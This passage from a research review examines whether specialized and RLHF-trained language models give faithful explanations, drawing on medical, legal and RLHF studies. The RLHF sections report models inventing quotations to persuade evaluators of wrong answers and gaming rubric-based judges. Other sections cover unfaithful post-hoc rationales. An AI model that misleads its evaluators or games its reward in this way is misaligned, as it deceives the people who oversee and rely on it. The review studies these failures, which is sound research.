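Here $s_{\text{visual}}$ measures how well the response matches a caption of the image, and $s_{\text{correct}}$ how well it matches the reference answer. MedGemma-4B scored lower than Gemma on clarity and coherence but higher overall, because it led 26.7 to 18.5 on visual accuracy and 17.6 to 13.1 on correctness. The medical model's text may have been more accurate. It may also have earned partial credit for plausible generalities, since the judge saw only the caption and not the image. Gong and colleagues compared the judge's rankings with those of two human annotators and found good agreement, but MedGemma-27B was the only medical model in that check.

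The prompts also differed, with the multiple-choice one asking for only a letter and the open-ended one asking the model to think step by step. If medical models gain more from writing out their reasoning, that reasoning may be affecting their answers, which would be evidence against the idea that it is decorative. To separate question format from content, Gong and colleagues turned 500 multiple-choice questions that had favoured the general models into open-ended ones. Lingshu-32B then beat its base model, while MedGemma-27B still lost to its own. This suggests that format matters for Lingshu, but the general models' lead would probably have shrunk somewhat on any retest, because the questions were selected for those models' good results.

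Multiple-choice scores can also be misleading. MedGemma-4B got 14.9% on questions with five options, which is worse than guessing, so it may have had trouble with the format or tended to choose tempting wrong options. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, found that reversing the order of two options raised MedGemma-4B's accuracy at detecting pneumonia from 56% to 75%. They also asked medical and general models to describe images freely and had GPT-5.1 make a diagnosis from each description. This recovered some information that the short answers had missed, but performance on the hardest tasks remained poor. Medical training gave no consistent advantage across their tests.

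### Why the scores can't be combined

All three main studies tested versions of MedGemma, but they measured different things. In the deletion test, only about 23% of the concepts it cited changed its answer when removed. In Bhowal and colleagues' editing test, it followed its edited reasoning 62% of the time. A faithful model could score low on the first test and high on the second, because a deletion often leaves enough evidence for the original answer, whereas the editing test counted only edits that implied a new one. The tests also used different sizes of MedGemma, one on written cases and the other on scans. The open-ended score in *Med-CMR* measures neither kind of dependence, so a model could get full marks with a rationale that had no influence on its answer.

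Across the studies, accuracy was a poor guide to the other qualities they measured. MedGemma-27B was the most accurate model in the deletion test but had the second-lowest faithfulness score. LLaVA-Med was much less accurate than MedGemma-4B but followed its inserted reasoning more often. In *Med-CMR*, three medical models were worse at choosing answers but better at writing them.

None of the three studies shows that medical training makes explanations more faithful, but their designs can't rule it out either. Two measured faithfulness without matched general models for comparison, and the third had matched models but didn't measure faithfulness. A much more direct test would be to run Gemma 3 27B through the same deletion test as MedGemma-27B, with repeated runs of the unedited questions to measure the noise.

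## An experiment on human feedback and its failed replication

Like medical training, RLHF could teach a model to defend wrong answers convincingly, and it usually comes before specialization. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that it did so in an experiment with human evaluators. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the experiment's code. When they corrected these problems for one of the three setups, RLHF made the model more accurate instead.

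### How approval can reward a persuasive error

Developers want to reward correctness, but an expert can take a long time to establish it. They therefore rely on quicker human judgments, which miss some errors. The reward model learns to imitate these judgments, including their mistakes, and training then reinforces whatever scores well. If an invented quotation helps a wrong answer score well, the model being trained will invent more quotations, even if nobody intends this, and these may also convince people.

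Suppose a model is right a fraction $a$ of the time, and a judge accepts a share $t$ of its right answers and a share $f$ of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is

$$A = a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

Each extra point of accuracy adds $t - f$ points of approval. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, ten points of accuracy add six points of approval. A judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has $t = f$, so extra accuracy adds none, and the model can gain approval only by making its answers more convincing.

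### More wrong answers accepted

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded each program for passing the two easiest tests. They did this to imitate evaluators in a pilot study, who had written only two or three simple tests per program.

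In the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so the freelancers could only search for relevant parts. They were experienced readers but not specialists in the subjects of the passages. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who were experienced programmers, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

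The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

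Training with the task-specific reward model barely changed correctness, but afterward evaluators accepted 24.1 percentage points more of the wrong reading answers and 18.3 points more of the wrong programs. These figures come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 for each setup. Treating the two sets of verdicts as independent gives 95% intervals of roughly 11 to 38 points for reading and 5 to 32 for programming, so it is clearer that acceptance rose than by how much.

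With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. Their error rate rose much more than their approval rate did, so they must also have rejected more right answers (about ten points more, if half the answers were right). Training seems to have made the answers harder to judge in general, as well as making the wrong ones more convincing.

One question was about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers' funds would increase. The original version argued in general terms, but the trained version invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited these as a reason for agreeing. In the programming task, an evaluator wrote four tests for one faulty program, and it passed them all. The evaluator was certain the program was correct, although it passed only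 27% of the benchmark's tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models by rewarding them for correct answers. These versions became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the persuasion. In the reading task, however, their arguments were generally unconvincing and left evaluators unsure.

The experiment measured persuasion and correctness, but not faithfulness. The reading model produced its answer first and then an argument for it, and nobody changed the passage to test what the answer depended on.

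### The missing story

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on this work. They ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model, and the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the paper. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that came with the code answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

They then found that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story, so it could recognize a wrong answer only if the answer looked implausible by itself. In the terms of the formula, $t$ and $f$ were probably close together, so the model being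 trained would have gained little reward by finding the right answer, and it rarely had the information to do so.

The preference for one letter is also the closest either study comes to evidence about faithfulness. A model that chooses B almost regardless of the question, then uses the story to justify that choice, is probably not giving its real reason, though nobody swapped the options to confirm this. The preference was already strong before the approval training, so that training can't be its only cause.

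Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of the design. They argued that people with only a few minutes can't check a long article either, and that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full text. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper never mentions the missing text and that the earlier judges had other information to help them.

The defence is reasonable for the reward model, since a hurried reader might well judge an argument without consulting the source. But the human evaluators in this experiment had the passage and could look up a quotation, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The defence is weaker for the model being trained. Limited computing power can force developers to shorten texts, but few would knowingly train a model on questions it usually can't answer.

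The problem was milder in the programming task. The training code cut short about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. But the reward depended on running the program, so it carried some information about correctness. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this training, and the programming result has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

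### Training with the full text

For the corrected experiment, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. An appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%. The reward also rose, so there was no sign of reward hacking, in which the reward rises without an improvement in what it is supposed to measure.

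They then shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the full text. But reward hacking, which they defined as a rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information. The newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered. The prompts describe a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story, which would make inventing quotations much less rewarding.

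Their definition is also narrower than the original finding, in which approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A model whose accuracy remains near chance could become more persuasive without meeting that definition. Detecting this would require human evaluators, and the replication had none. It also covered only one of the three setups, so it doesn't show whether people would have found the corrected model's remaining errors more convincing.

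Even if they had, people might have accepted fewer errors overall. The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted is $(1-a)f$. Suppose the corrected training had made wrong answers as persuasive as the original training did, raising $f$ from 46.7% to 70.2%. Because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, accepted errors would still have fallen from about 24% to 20% of all answers. In the original experiment, the same calculation gives a rise from about 22% to 35%. A more accurate model can therefore do less total harm even if each of its errors is harder to spot.

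Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, but attribute it to training on feedback from users rather than from the paid annotators that RLHF usually relies on. Flattery is a related problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes evidence that human evaluators tend to prefer responses that match a user's beliefs, and notes that OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

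*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further experimental evidence that approval and honesty can diverge. It reports that the share of a model's responses receiving the top satisfaction rating rose sharply after RLHF, to more than 80%. In one of its benchmarks, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements all became more common.

### Weak and strong judges

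If missing information was the main problem, a better judge should reduce it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training the same small general model on medical prompts, once with each of two judges. Each judge was a language model that marked responses against a checklist written for the prompt. The weaker judge agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of checklist items, and the better judge agreed on 92%.

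At regular intervals during training, they calculated what share of the model's newly gained credit the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Undeserved credit often went to responses that met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied a required statement.

However, training with a stronger judge did not ensure better responses. Judges that rated overall quality without the checklist preferred the original model to one trained with a stronger judge. The trained model's responses were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. A judge can mark every checklist item accurately and still miss an important kind of error if the checklist has no item for it. All the judges were language models, so these results support the proposed mechanism but don't show how often experts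 would be misled.

### When an expert can't check the answer

The lesson that survives the dispute is that training on approval is riskiest when the judge can't check the answer. Experts can often check it, as when a cardiologist reads an answer about a textbook case and knows the right treatment or can look it up. But the cardiologist is much closer to the position of the reward model without the story when the patient's record runs to hundreds of pages, a scan is missing, or the outcome won't be known for months.

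Mental health care has the last of these problems. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses using shared instructions. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews revealed three orientations, each with a different priority: safety, keeping the person engaged, and culture. A reward model trained on their average ratings would learn a compromise that perhaps none of them would endorse. Their disagreement about values makes their approval a poor test of correctness, though it doesn't prove that they missed errors.

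Narrower questions may help raters agree. For *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), three clinicians labelled specific kinds of errors and rated two other qualities, and their agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.91. The two studies used different statistics and tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Clinicians can agree and still be wrong, but a reward model is more likely to learn to detect an error that they identify consistently.

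*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes how Google trained AMIE, a medical dialogue system, using some feedback from experts. For 1,473 comparisons of advice on cardiology cases, the developers paired an expert's recommendation with AMIE's and treated the expert's as better by default. The experts' advice was shorter and more specific, so the developers first rewrote AMIE's in the same style. Otherwise, the reward model could have learned just to prefer short answers. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) found this kind of problem in models that interpret medical images, whose responses became as short as the reference answers without becoming more medically accurate.

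Another approach is to give the judge the facts of the case. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model through simulated consultations, which another language model scored using the details of each case. In one case, a woman with swollen lips says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" unless the doctor asks for its name. Some blood pressure drugs can cause this swelling, so the doctor needs to ask, and a judge who knows the case can check whether the model did. In tests with difficult simulated patients, diagnostic accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. Clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained version in 87.6% of 97 cases. Accuracy and clinicians' approval rose together, although the training didn't use the clinicians' preferences.

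Experts' preferences don't always follow accuracy, though. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a medical model on fertility patients' records, then rewarded it for matching the original doctors' treatment decisions. The second stage raised average accuracy only from 76.7% to 77.1%. In a blinded comparison on 100 cases, doctors chose the version without the second stage as best 51.2% of the time and the version with it 26.2%. They also rated the earlier version's reasoning slightly higher.

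But accuracy in this study meant agreement with the original treatment plan, which the doctors chose only 22.7% of the time. They may have had good reasons to prefer other plans, so the result doesn't show that they favoured wrong answers. It does resemble Wen and colleagues' finding that training on correctness alone can leave a model's explanations less convincing.

None of these studies trained a model on specialists' approval and then measured how often specialists accepted its errors. A direct test would repeat the original experiment with feedback from specialists such as cardiologists, and vary whether they had the full record and enough time to read it.

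Even cardiologists with the full record could check only whether the answer and the stated facts were right. The record doesn't show what drove the model's answer, so when judging faithfulness they would be like the reward model without the story. If instruction tuning does make explanations more faithful, as the small before-and-after comparisons weakly suggested, it must do so in some way other than through experts spotting unfaithful ones.

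## A criminal-law model in which ratings and responsiveness rose together

In *JPO* (August 2026), Kang, Liu and colleagues trained general models to predict Chinese criminal judgments with a method they named Juris Policy Optimization. A program calculated the reward from court records, so training didn't depend on human approval. Legal experts still rated the trained model's rationales far higher than the original model's. The trained model's answers also responded much more reliably when someone changed a decisive fact in the case, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that specialization only makes explanations more persuasive.

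### Four steps and three rewards

The model reads the facts of a case and predicts which articles of the criminal code apply, the charge and the sentence. Before answering, it writes a rationale that covers the facts, statutes, charge and sentence in turn. In one published example, a man pushed his neighbour during a quarrel over drainage pipes and broke the neighbour's leg. The rationale lists these facts, matches them to Article 234 on intentional injury and names that charge. It then gives the penalty for a minor injury, which is up to three years in prison, and arrives at a sentence of ten months, compared with the twelve the court had imposed.

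Most datasets of judgments contain no step-by-step rationales, so a larger general model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote them for the first stage of training. It was given both the case and the court's judgment. Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on about 240,000 cases to reproduce the larger model's four steps and the court's decision. As with the medical models that learned from written rationales, nothing in this stage checks whether a smaller model's rationale matches what drove its own decision.

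The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 9,700 cases, with the reward

$$R = 0.75\,R_{\text{legal}} + 0.0625\,R_{\text{structure}} + 0.1875\,R_{\text{consistency}}.$$

$R_{\text{legal}}$ combines scores for the required format, the articles, the charge and the sentence. The article score multiplies the share of predicted articles that are right by the share of right articles that the model predicted, so both omissions and extra guesses lower it. The charge score works the same way. If the court imposed a sentence $S$ and the model predicted $\hat S$, the sentence score is

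$$\exp\left(-3\,\frac{|\hat S - S|}{S}\right).$$

A prediction of ten months instead of twelve scores 0.61. In another published case, the model predicted eight months where the court had imposed five, which scores 0.17.

$R_{\text{structure}}$ gives credit for each of the four steps that appears, with more for longer steps, up to a limit. $R_{\text{consistency}}$ averages three scores. The first is the probability of the predicted articles given the facts, according to a simple statistical model of past cases. The second comes from a table of how closely each article is associated with each charge. The third is how typical the predicted sentence is for the predicted charge.

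The program computes $R_{\text{consistency}}$ by comparing the articles, charge and sentence in the final answer with the case and with past judgments. Despite its name, the score does not depend on the argument in the rationale, so a different argument with the same final answer would get the same score. Only the format and structure scores depend on the text of the four steps, and they cover its layout and length. The reward therefore measures neither faithfulness nor persuasiveness, and any improvement in either is a side effect.

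### Ratings from three legal experts

Three legal experts compared the rationales of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model, at three points: before training, after fine-tuning and after the full method. Each expert read all three versions for 800 cases, in random order and without knowing which was which, and marked every step as satisfactory or not. These are the average shares of satisfactory steps:

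| Model | Facts | Statutes | Charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Full method | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The experts' agreement was substantial, at 0.73, so the ranking does not depend on one generous rater. But the experts could probably recognize the original model, because it wrote all four steps only 44% of the time, by an automatic count on the same dataset. They would also hardly rate a missing step as satisfactory. The fine-tuned and fully trained models both wrote all four steps more than 90% of the time, so the comparison between those two is fairer.

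The model's accuracy in predicting articles also rose, from 0.618 to 0.893 with fine-tuning and then to 0.937 with reinforcement learning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The experts' ratings of the statutory step rose by 0.15 each time, even though reinforcement learning improved the predictions much less. Some of the second rise in ratings therefore probably came from changes in the text of the explanations. The arguments may have become sounder or only more convincing, and a satisfactory-or-not rating can't distinguish between the two.

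The answers still seem to have mattered a great deal. Kang and colleagues report that their consistency score correlated at 0.72 with the experts' ratings of the overall reasoning, and present this as evidence that the score tracks the quality of reasoning. But the score is calculated from the facts and the final answer, so the correlation could equally mean that experts tended to approve of rationales that ended in a plausible judgment. Pooling the three versions of the model would also inflate the correlation, since the fully trained version did better on both measures.

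Whatever the mixture, this study is strong evidence that specialization can raise experts' ratings, because it compares the same model with and without specialization, uses several experts and covers far more cases than most of the medical studies.

### Changing one decisive fact

In each of 500 test cases, people with legal training changed one fact that should alter the outcome, such as the severity of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the sum of money. Under Article 234, for example, a serious injury raises the sentencing range from up to three years to three to ten years, so a model that still answered ten months after the neighbour's injury became serious would fail. The article, charge or sentence moved in the legally expected direction in 43% of cases for the original model, 61% after fine-tuning and 83% after the full method.

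With 500 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so chance can't explain the rise. Every edit was also designed to change the correct answer, so an unchanged answer is a mistake. This makes the edits easier to interpret than those in the audit of medical exam questions, where the original answer often remained right.

Kang and colleagues report no control edits (changes that should not affect the outcome), so some of the movement could be random. A model whose sentences varied at random would move in the expected direction up to half the time. The original model's 0.43 may therefore reflect very little real responsiveness, though random variation could not produce 0.83.

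A high score on edited cases can still be misleading. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases that differ in one decisive condition, so that the facts establish the charge in only one case of each pair. After fine-tuning on such pairs, the general model Qwen3-8B judged about 99% of new ones correctly. Wang and colleagues then tested it on cases from another collection, with the decisive facts removed or only the accusation left. It found the charge established 96.5% of the time, up from 63.0% before fine-tuning. It had probably learned to recognize the edits in the training pairs and had become worse at noticing missing evidence.

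The model in *JPO* did not train on edited cases, so it had less opportunity to learn this shortcut. But injury grades and drug quantities correspond directly to thresholds in the law. A model could learn those thresholds and still handle a subtler change badly, such as new evidence that the defendant acted in self-defence.

### Rationales written towards a known verdict

The most informative comparison concerns how the teacher wrote its rationales. In early experiments, the teacher tended to state the judgment first and then justify it. Kang and colleagues therefore wrote a prompt that made it proceed from the facts to the sentence. To measure the effect, they generated the rationales again with an answer-first prompt and repeated the training with everything else unchanged. Their results can be set beside those of the earlier stages:

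| Model | Teacher's rationales | Sentence score | Share moving in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.211 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | forward | 0.422 | 0.61 |
| Full method | answer-first | 0.522 | 0.60 |
| Full method | forward | 0.551 | 0.83 |

Answer-first rationales lowered the sentence score by only 0.029, roughly the difference between being off by 20% on every sentence and being off by 22%. But the share of answers that moved in the expected direction fell by 23 percentage points. Someone who tested both models only on ordinary cases would have had little reason to prefer either.

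In the two middle rows, the model trained on answer-first rationales with the full method predicted sentences much better than the model only fine-tuned on forward rationales, but it was no more responsive to decisive facts. Predicting sentences better on ordinary cases was evidently not enough to produce the jump to 0.83.

The student model, cases and reward were the same, so the difference probably came from how the training rationales were constructed. The teacher's ability seems to have mattered less. Forward rationales from a 7-billion-parameter teacher led to a final sentence score of 0.532, slightly above the 0.522 from the 72-billion-parameter teacher's answer-first rationales. Kang and colleagues did not report responsiveness for the smaller teacher's student.

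One possible mechanism is the order of the text. A model that writes "serious injury" before choosing a sentence length can use those words when it produces the number. If it has learned to choose the verdict first, the facts it writes afterwards cannot affect that choice.

A more tightly controlled experiment in mathematics supports this interpretation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 problems, kept only those with correct answers, and trained copies of the model on them. These are the copies' scores on a separate set of competition problems:

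| How the model wrote the training solutions | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Without seeing the answer | 95.1% |
| Seeing the answer, with an instruction to reason towards it | 78.9% |
| Seeing the answer, with an instruction to derive the solution first | 90.7% |

Every training solution was correct, so checking final answers would not have revealed the problem. The instruction to reason towards the answer caused most of the damage, and seeing the answer caused relatively little. The affected solutions often stated the answer near the start, and the trained model did the same on new problems.

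Lee and colleagues measured accuracy, not faithfulness, and found no loss on multiple-choice questions, which require less derivation. Predicting a charge from a familiar set of facts may be closer to multiple choice than to competition mathematics. That could explain why answer-first rationales lowered the legal model's sentence score so little.

The legal comparison also has weaknesses. The answer-first prompt was also unconstrained, so its rationales may have differed in structure as well as order. Kang and colleagues give one result for each prompt, so the variation between training runs is unknown. They also don't report the answer-first model's responsiveness before reinforcement learning, so the damage to responsiveness could have occurred before or during it.

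The forward-writing teacher did not work out the judgments for itself either. Its prompt included the court's decision and asked for reasoning that led to it. *JPO* acknowledges that such rationales may be post-hoc. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers secretly replaced the right answer shown to a teacher model with a wrong one. The teacher justified the wrong answer 59.1% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance. A teacher that had to reach its own verdict might produce even better training material, as it did in the mathematics experiment, but nobody has tried this with the legal model.

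In the published drainage case, the rationale gives the man's surrender and confession as reasons for reducing his sentence to ten months, but the printed facts mention neither. In a second published case, the rationale cites a settlement of 22,000 yuan, but the printed facts give no amount. The printed cases may be abridged. If they aren't, the model may have learned from a teacher that had to explain lenient sentences to add mitigating facts without support.

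### Legal skill and the real reasons

Kang and colleagues conclude that the rationales "drive the prediction rather than decorate it". The experiment with edited facts can't establish this, because it measures only how often the predicted outcome moved in the expected direction. A model that wrote no rationale could score 0.83 if it had learned the law well enough. Changing a fact may change both the answer and the rationale without the rationale affecting the answer.

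One could test the link by changing "minor injury" to "serious injury" in the rationale's first step, keeping the facts of the drainage case the same, and checking whether the model gives a harsher sentence. *JPO* reports neither such an experiment nor how often the rationale mentioned the edited fact.

Good performance cannot replace these tests. *RFEval* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes legal decisions and tests whether a model's answer follows reasoning that researchers have altered. Adjusted for model and task, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31).

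A model can also respond properly to decisive facts and still be swayed by facts it should ignore. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed legally irrelevant details in Chinese criminal cases, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, or the level of the court. On average, such a change altered the predicted sentence in more than 15% of cases. Some of this variation was random, but nearly all the models also showed systematic bias, and more accurate models tended to be more biased. Where a defendant's sex made a difference, models were generally more lenient towards women, as human judges have been in earlier studies.

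*JPO* rewards a model for matching real sentences, so copying any such bias in the courts would raise its score. The rationale would probably still cite only the injury and the confession. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example from outside law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 a year and gave occupation as the main reason. The prediction reversed when researchers changed the person's race and marital status but kept the occupation the same. A model could pass all 500 legal edits and still give explanations like Claude's, because those edits changed only facts that ought to matter.

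In *JPO*, experts marked whether the statutory step in a rationale was satisfactory, but nobody tested whether the sentence the model gave depended on the statute it cited. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) attempted such a test in *Cited but Not Consulted* by keeping the facts of a case fixed and changing the legal provision at issue. One of the models they tested was a reproduction of Legal-Δ, a law-trained model whose training method *JPO* had outperformed. When they replaced the human-rights article on private life with the one on torture, this model's verdict changed in 33% of cases, compared with 31% to 59% for five general models of the same size or smaller.

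An unchanged verdict may be correct here, since a state can violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at 12 contract questions where the right answer did change. The models changed their verdicts on only 50% to 67% of these, though they nearly always named the right provision when told to. Twelve questions are too few to rank the models, but they do show that a model can cite the right provision and still give a verdict that doesn't follow from it.

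### The missing ratings

The three experts rated the original model, the fine-tuned model and the fully trained model that learned from forward rationales. *JPO* gives no expert ratings for the fully trained model that learned from answer-first rationales. Comparing the ratings of the two fully trained models would test the claim most directly, because their responsiveness to decisive facts differs by 23 points. They also predict sentences almost equally well, so better answers could explain little of any difference in ratings.

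Lawyers might well find both models' rationales about equally satisfactory, because the reward gave both models the same credit for complete steps of sufficient length. Their ratings would then not reveal a large difference in how the models use evidence. But they might instead notice that one model's rationales work backwards from the verdict, and rate them lower. The ratings would then give some information about how the model reached its answer, at least when the fault is visible in the text.

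## Doctors making diagnoses with model explanations

The legal experts in *JPO* rated rationales but didn't use them to make decisions, so the study didn't test the third statement, that experts act on the more convincing rationale. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, but none of them was a doctor diagnosing a patient. Other experiments have come closer by giving doctors cases along with advice that was sometimes wrong.

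### Radiologists with three kinds of advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz and combined a short history with CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses freely instead of choosing from options.

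The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The ranked list gave five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. The step-by-step explanation set out the reasoning towards a single diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more often than those who saw the standard output (0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the ranked list (3.2 to 16.3). The ranked lists and step-by-step explanations were both about 200 words long, so length is unlikely to explain the gap between those two groups. The advantage over the standard output is less certain because its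 interval barely excludes zero.

On cases from their own field, specialists also scored higher than the control group, by 13.0 points with step-by-step explanations, 7.9 with the standard output and 3.7 with the list. General radiologists showed a similar pattern across all 20 cases, although the advantage of step-by-step explanations over the standard output was borderline (p = 0.0504). Radiologists could name several fields, so the two groups overlap. These figures combine cases where GPT-4's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether specialists were better at rejecting its errors.

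### When GPT-4 was wrong

Spitzer and colleagues also counted how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 (for the ranked list, the same as its top suggestion):

| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
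| Ranked list | 65% | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with the step-by-step explanation and the standard output, so the added detail neither misled them more nor helped them catch errors. However, GPT-4 made only four errors in the step-by-step condition. Its errors also differed between conditions, and some may have been easier to spot than others.

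The researchers attribute the higher accuracy to radiologists' ability to check the reasoning and override mistakes. That fits the comparison with the ranked list, but not the comparison with the standard output. If GPT-4 is right a fraction $q$ of the time, radiologists follow a share $h$ of its right diagnoses, and they still reach the right answer on a share $o$ of its errors, their accuracy is

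$$A = q\,h + (1-q)\,o.$$

Calculated from the published percentages and group sizes, $h$ was about 0.889 with the standard output and 0.924 with the step-by-step explanation. The first term is then 0.75 × 0.889 = 0.667 for the standard output and 0.80 × 0.924 = 0.739 for the explanation. This 7.2-point difference accounts for the whole gain. More than half of it comes from GPT-4 being right on one more case, so the gain reflects the prompt's effect on the model more than the explanation's effect on the radiologists.

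The step-by-step group still did better in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the difference was not significant in a comparison limited to cases where the diagnosis and explanation were both right in every format, or both wrong in every format. In those cases, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the standard-output group 89.6%. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this restriction removes the cases where the advice could matter most.

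Radiologists were also slightly more likely to follow a correct diagnosis when the step-by-step explanation was wrong than when it was right. They may have recognized the diagnosis as correct and sensibly ignored the faulty reasoning, but the result suggests that they judged the conclusion more than the argument. They rated the three kinds of advice as about equally helpful, so their ratings were a poor indicator of how the advice affected their accuracy.

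### Laypeople and primary care physicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether expertise protects people from persuasive explanations. They asked 623 laypeople to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles, and asked 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, to name the disease in photographs of various skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

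Everyone assessed 12 images with and without a model's prediction. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four formats: the prediction and its confidence alone, or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. They also randomized whether people saw the prediction before or after making their own diagnosis. For laypeople, the model was always right on 10 images and wrong on two. These are the changes in their accuracy:

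| Format | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Most of the effect came from the prediction. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by another 6.5 when the model was wrong. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, the explanation widened the accuracy gap between right and wrong advice by 4.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 9.3).

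Even so, by these figures, written explanations raise laypeople's overall accuracy more than the prediction alone does when the model is right more than about 58% of the time ($4.8q > 6.5(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of cases the model gets right). In the experiment, the model was right 83% of the time, and overall accuracy rose by 7.7 points with written explanations and 4.8 points with the prediction alone.

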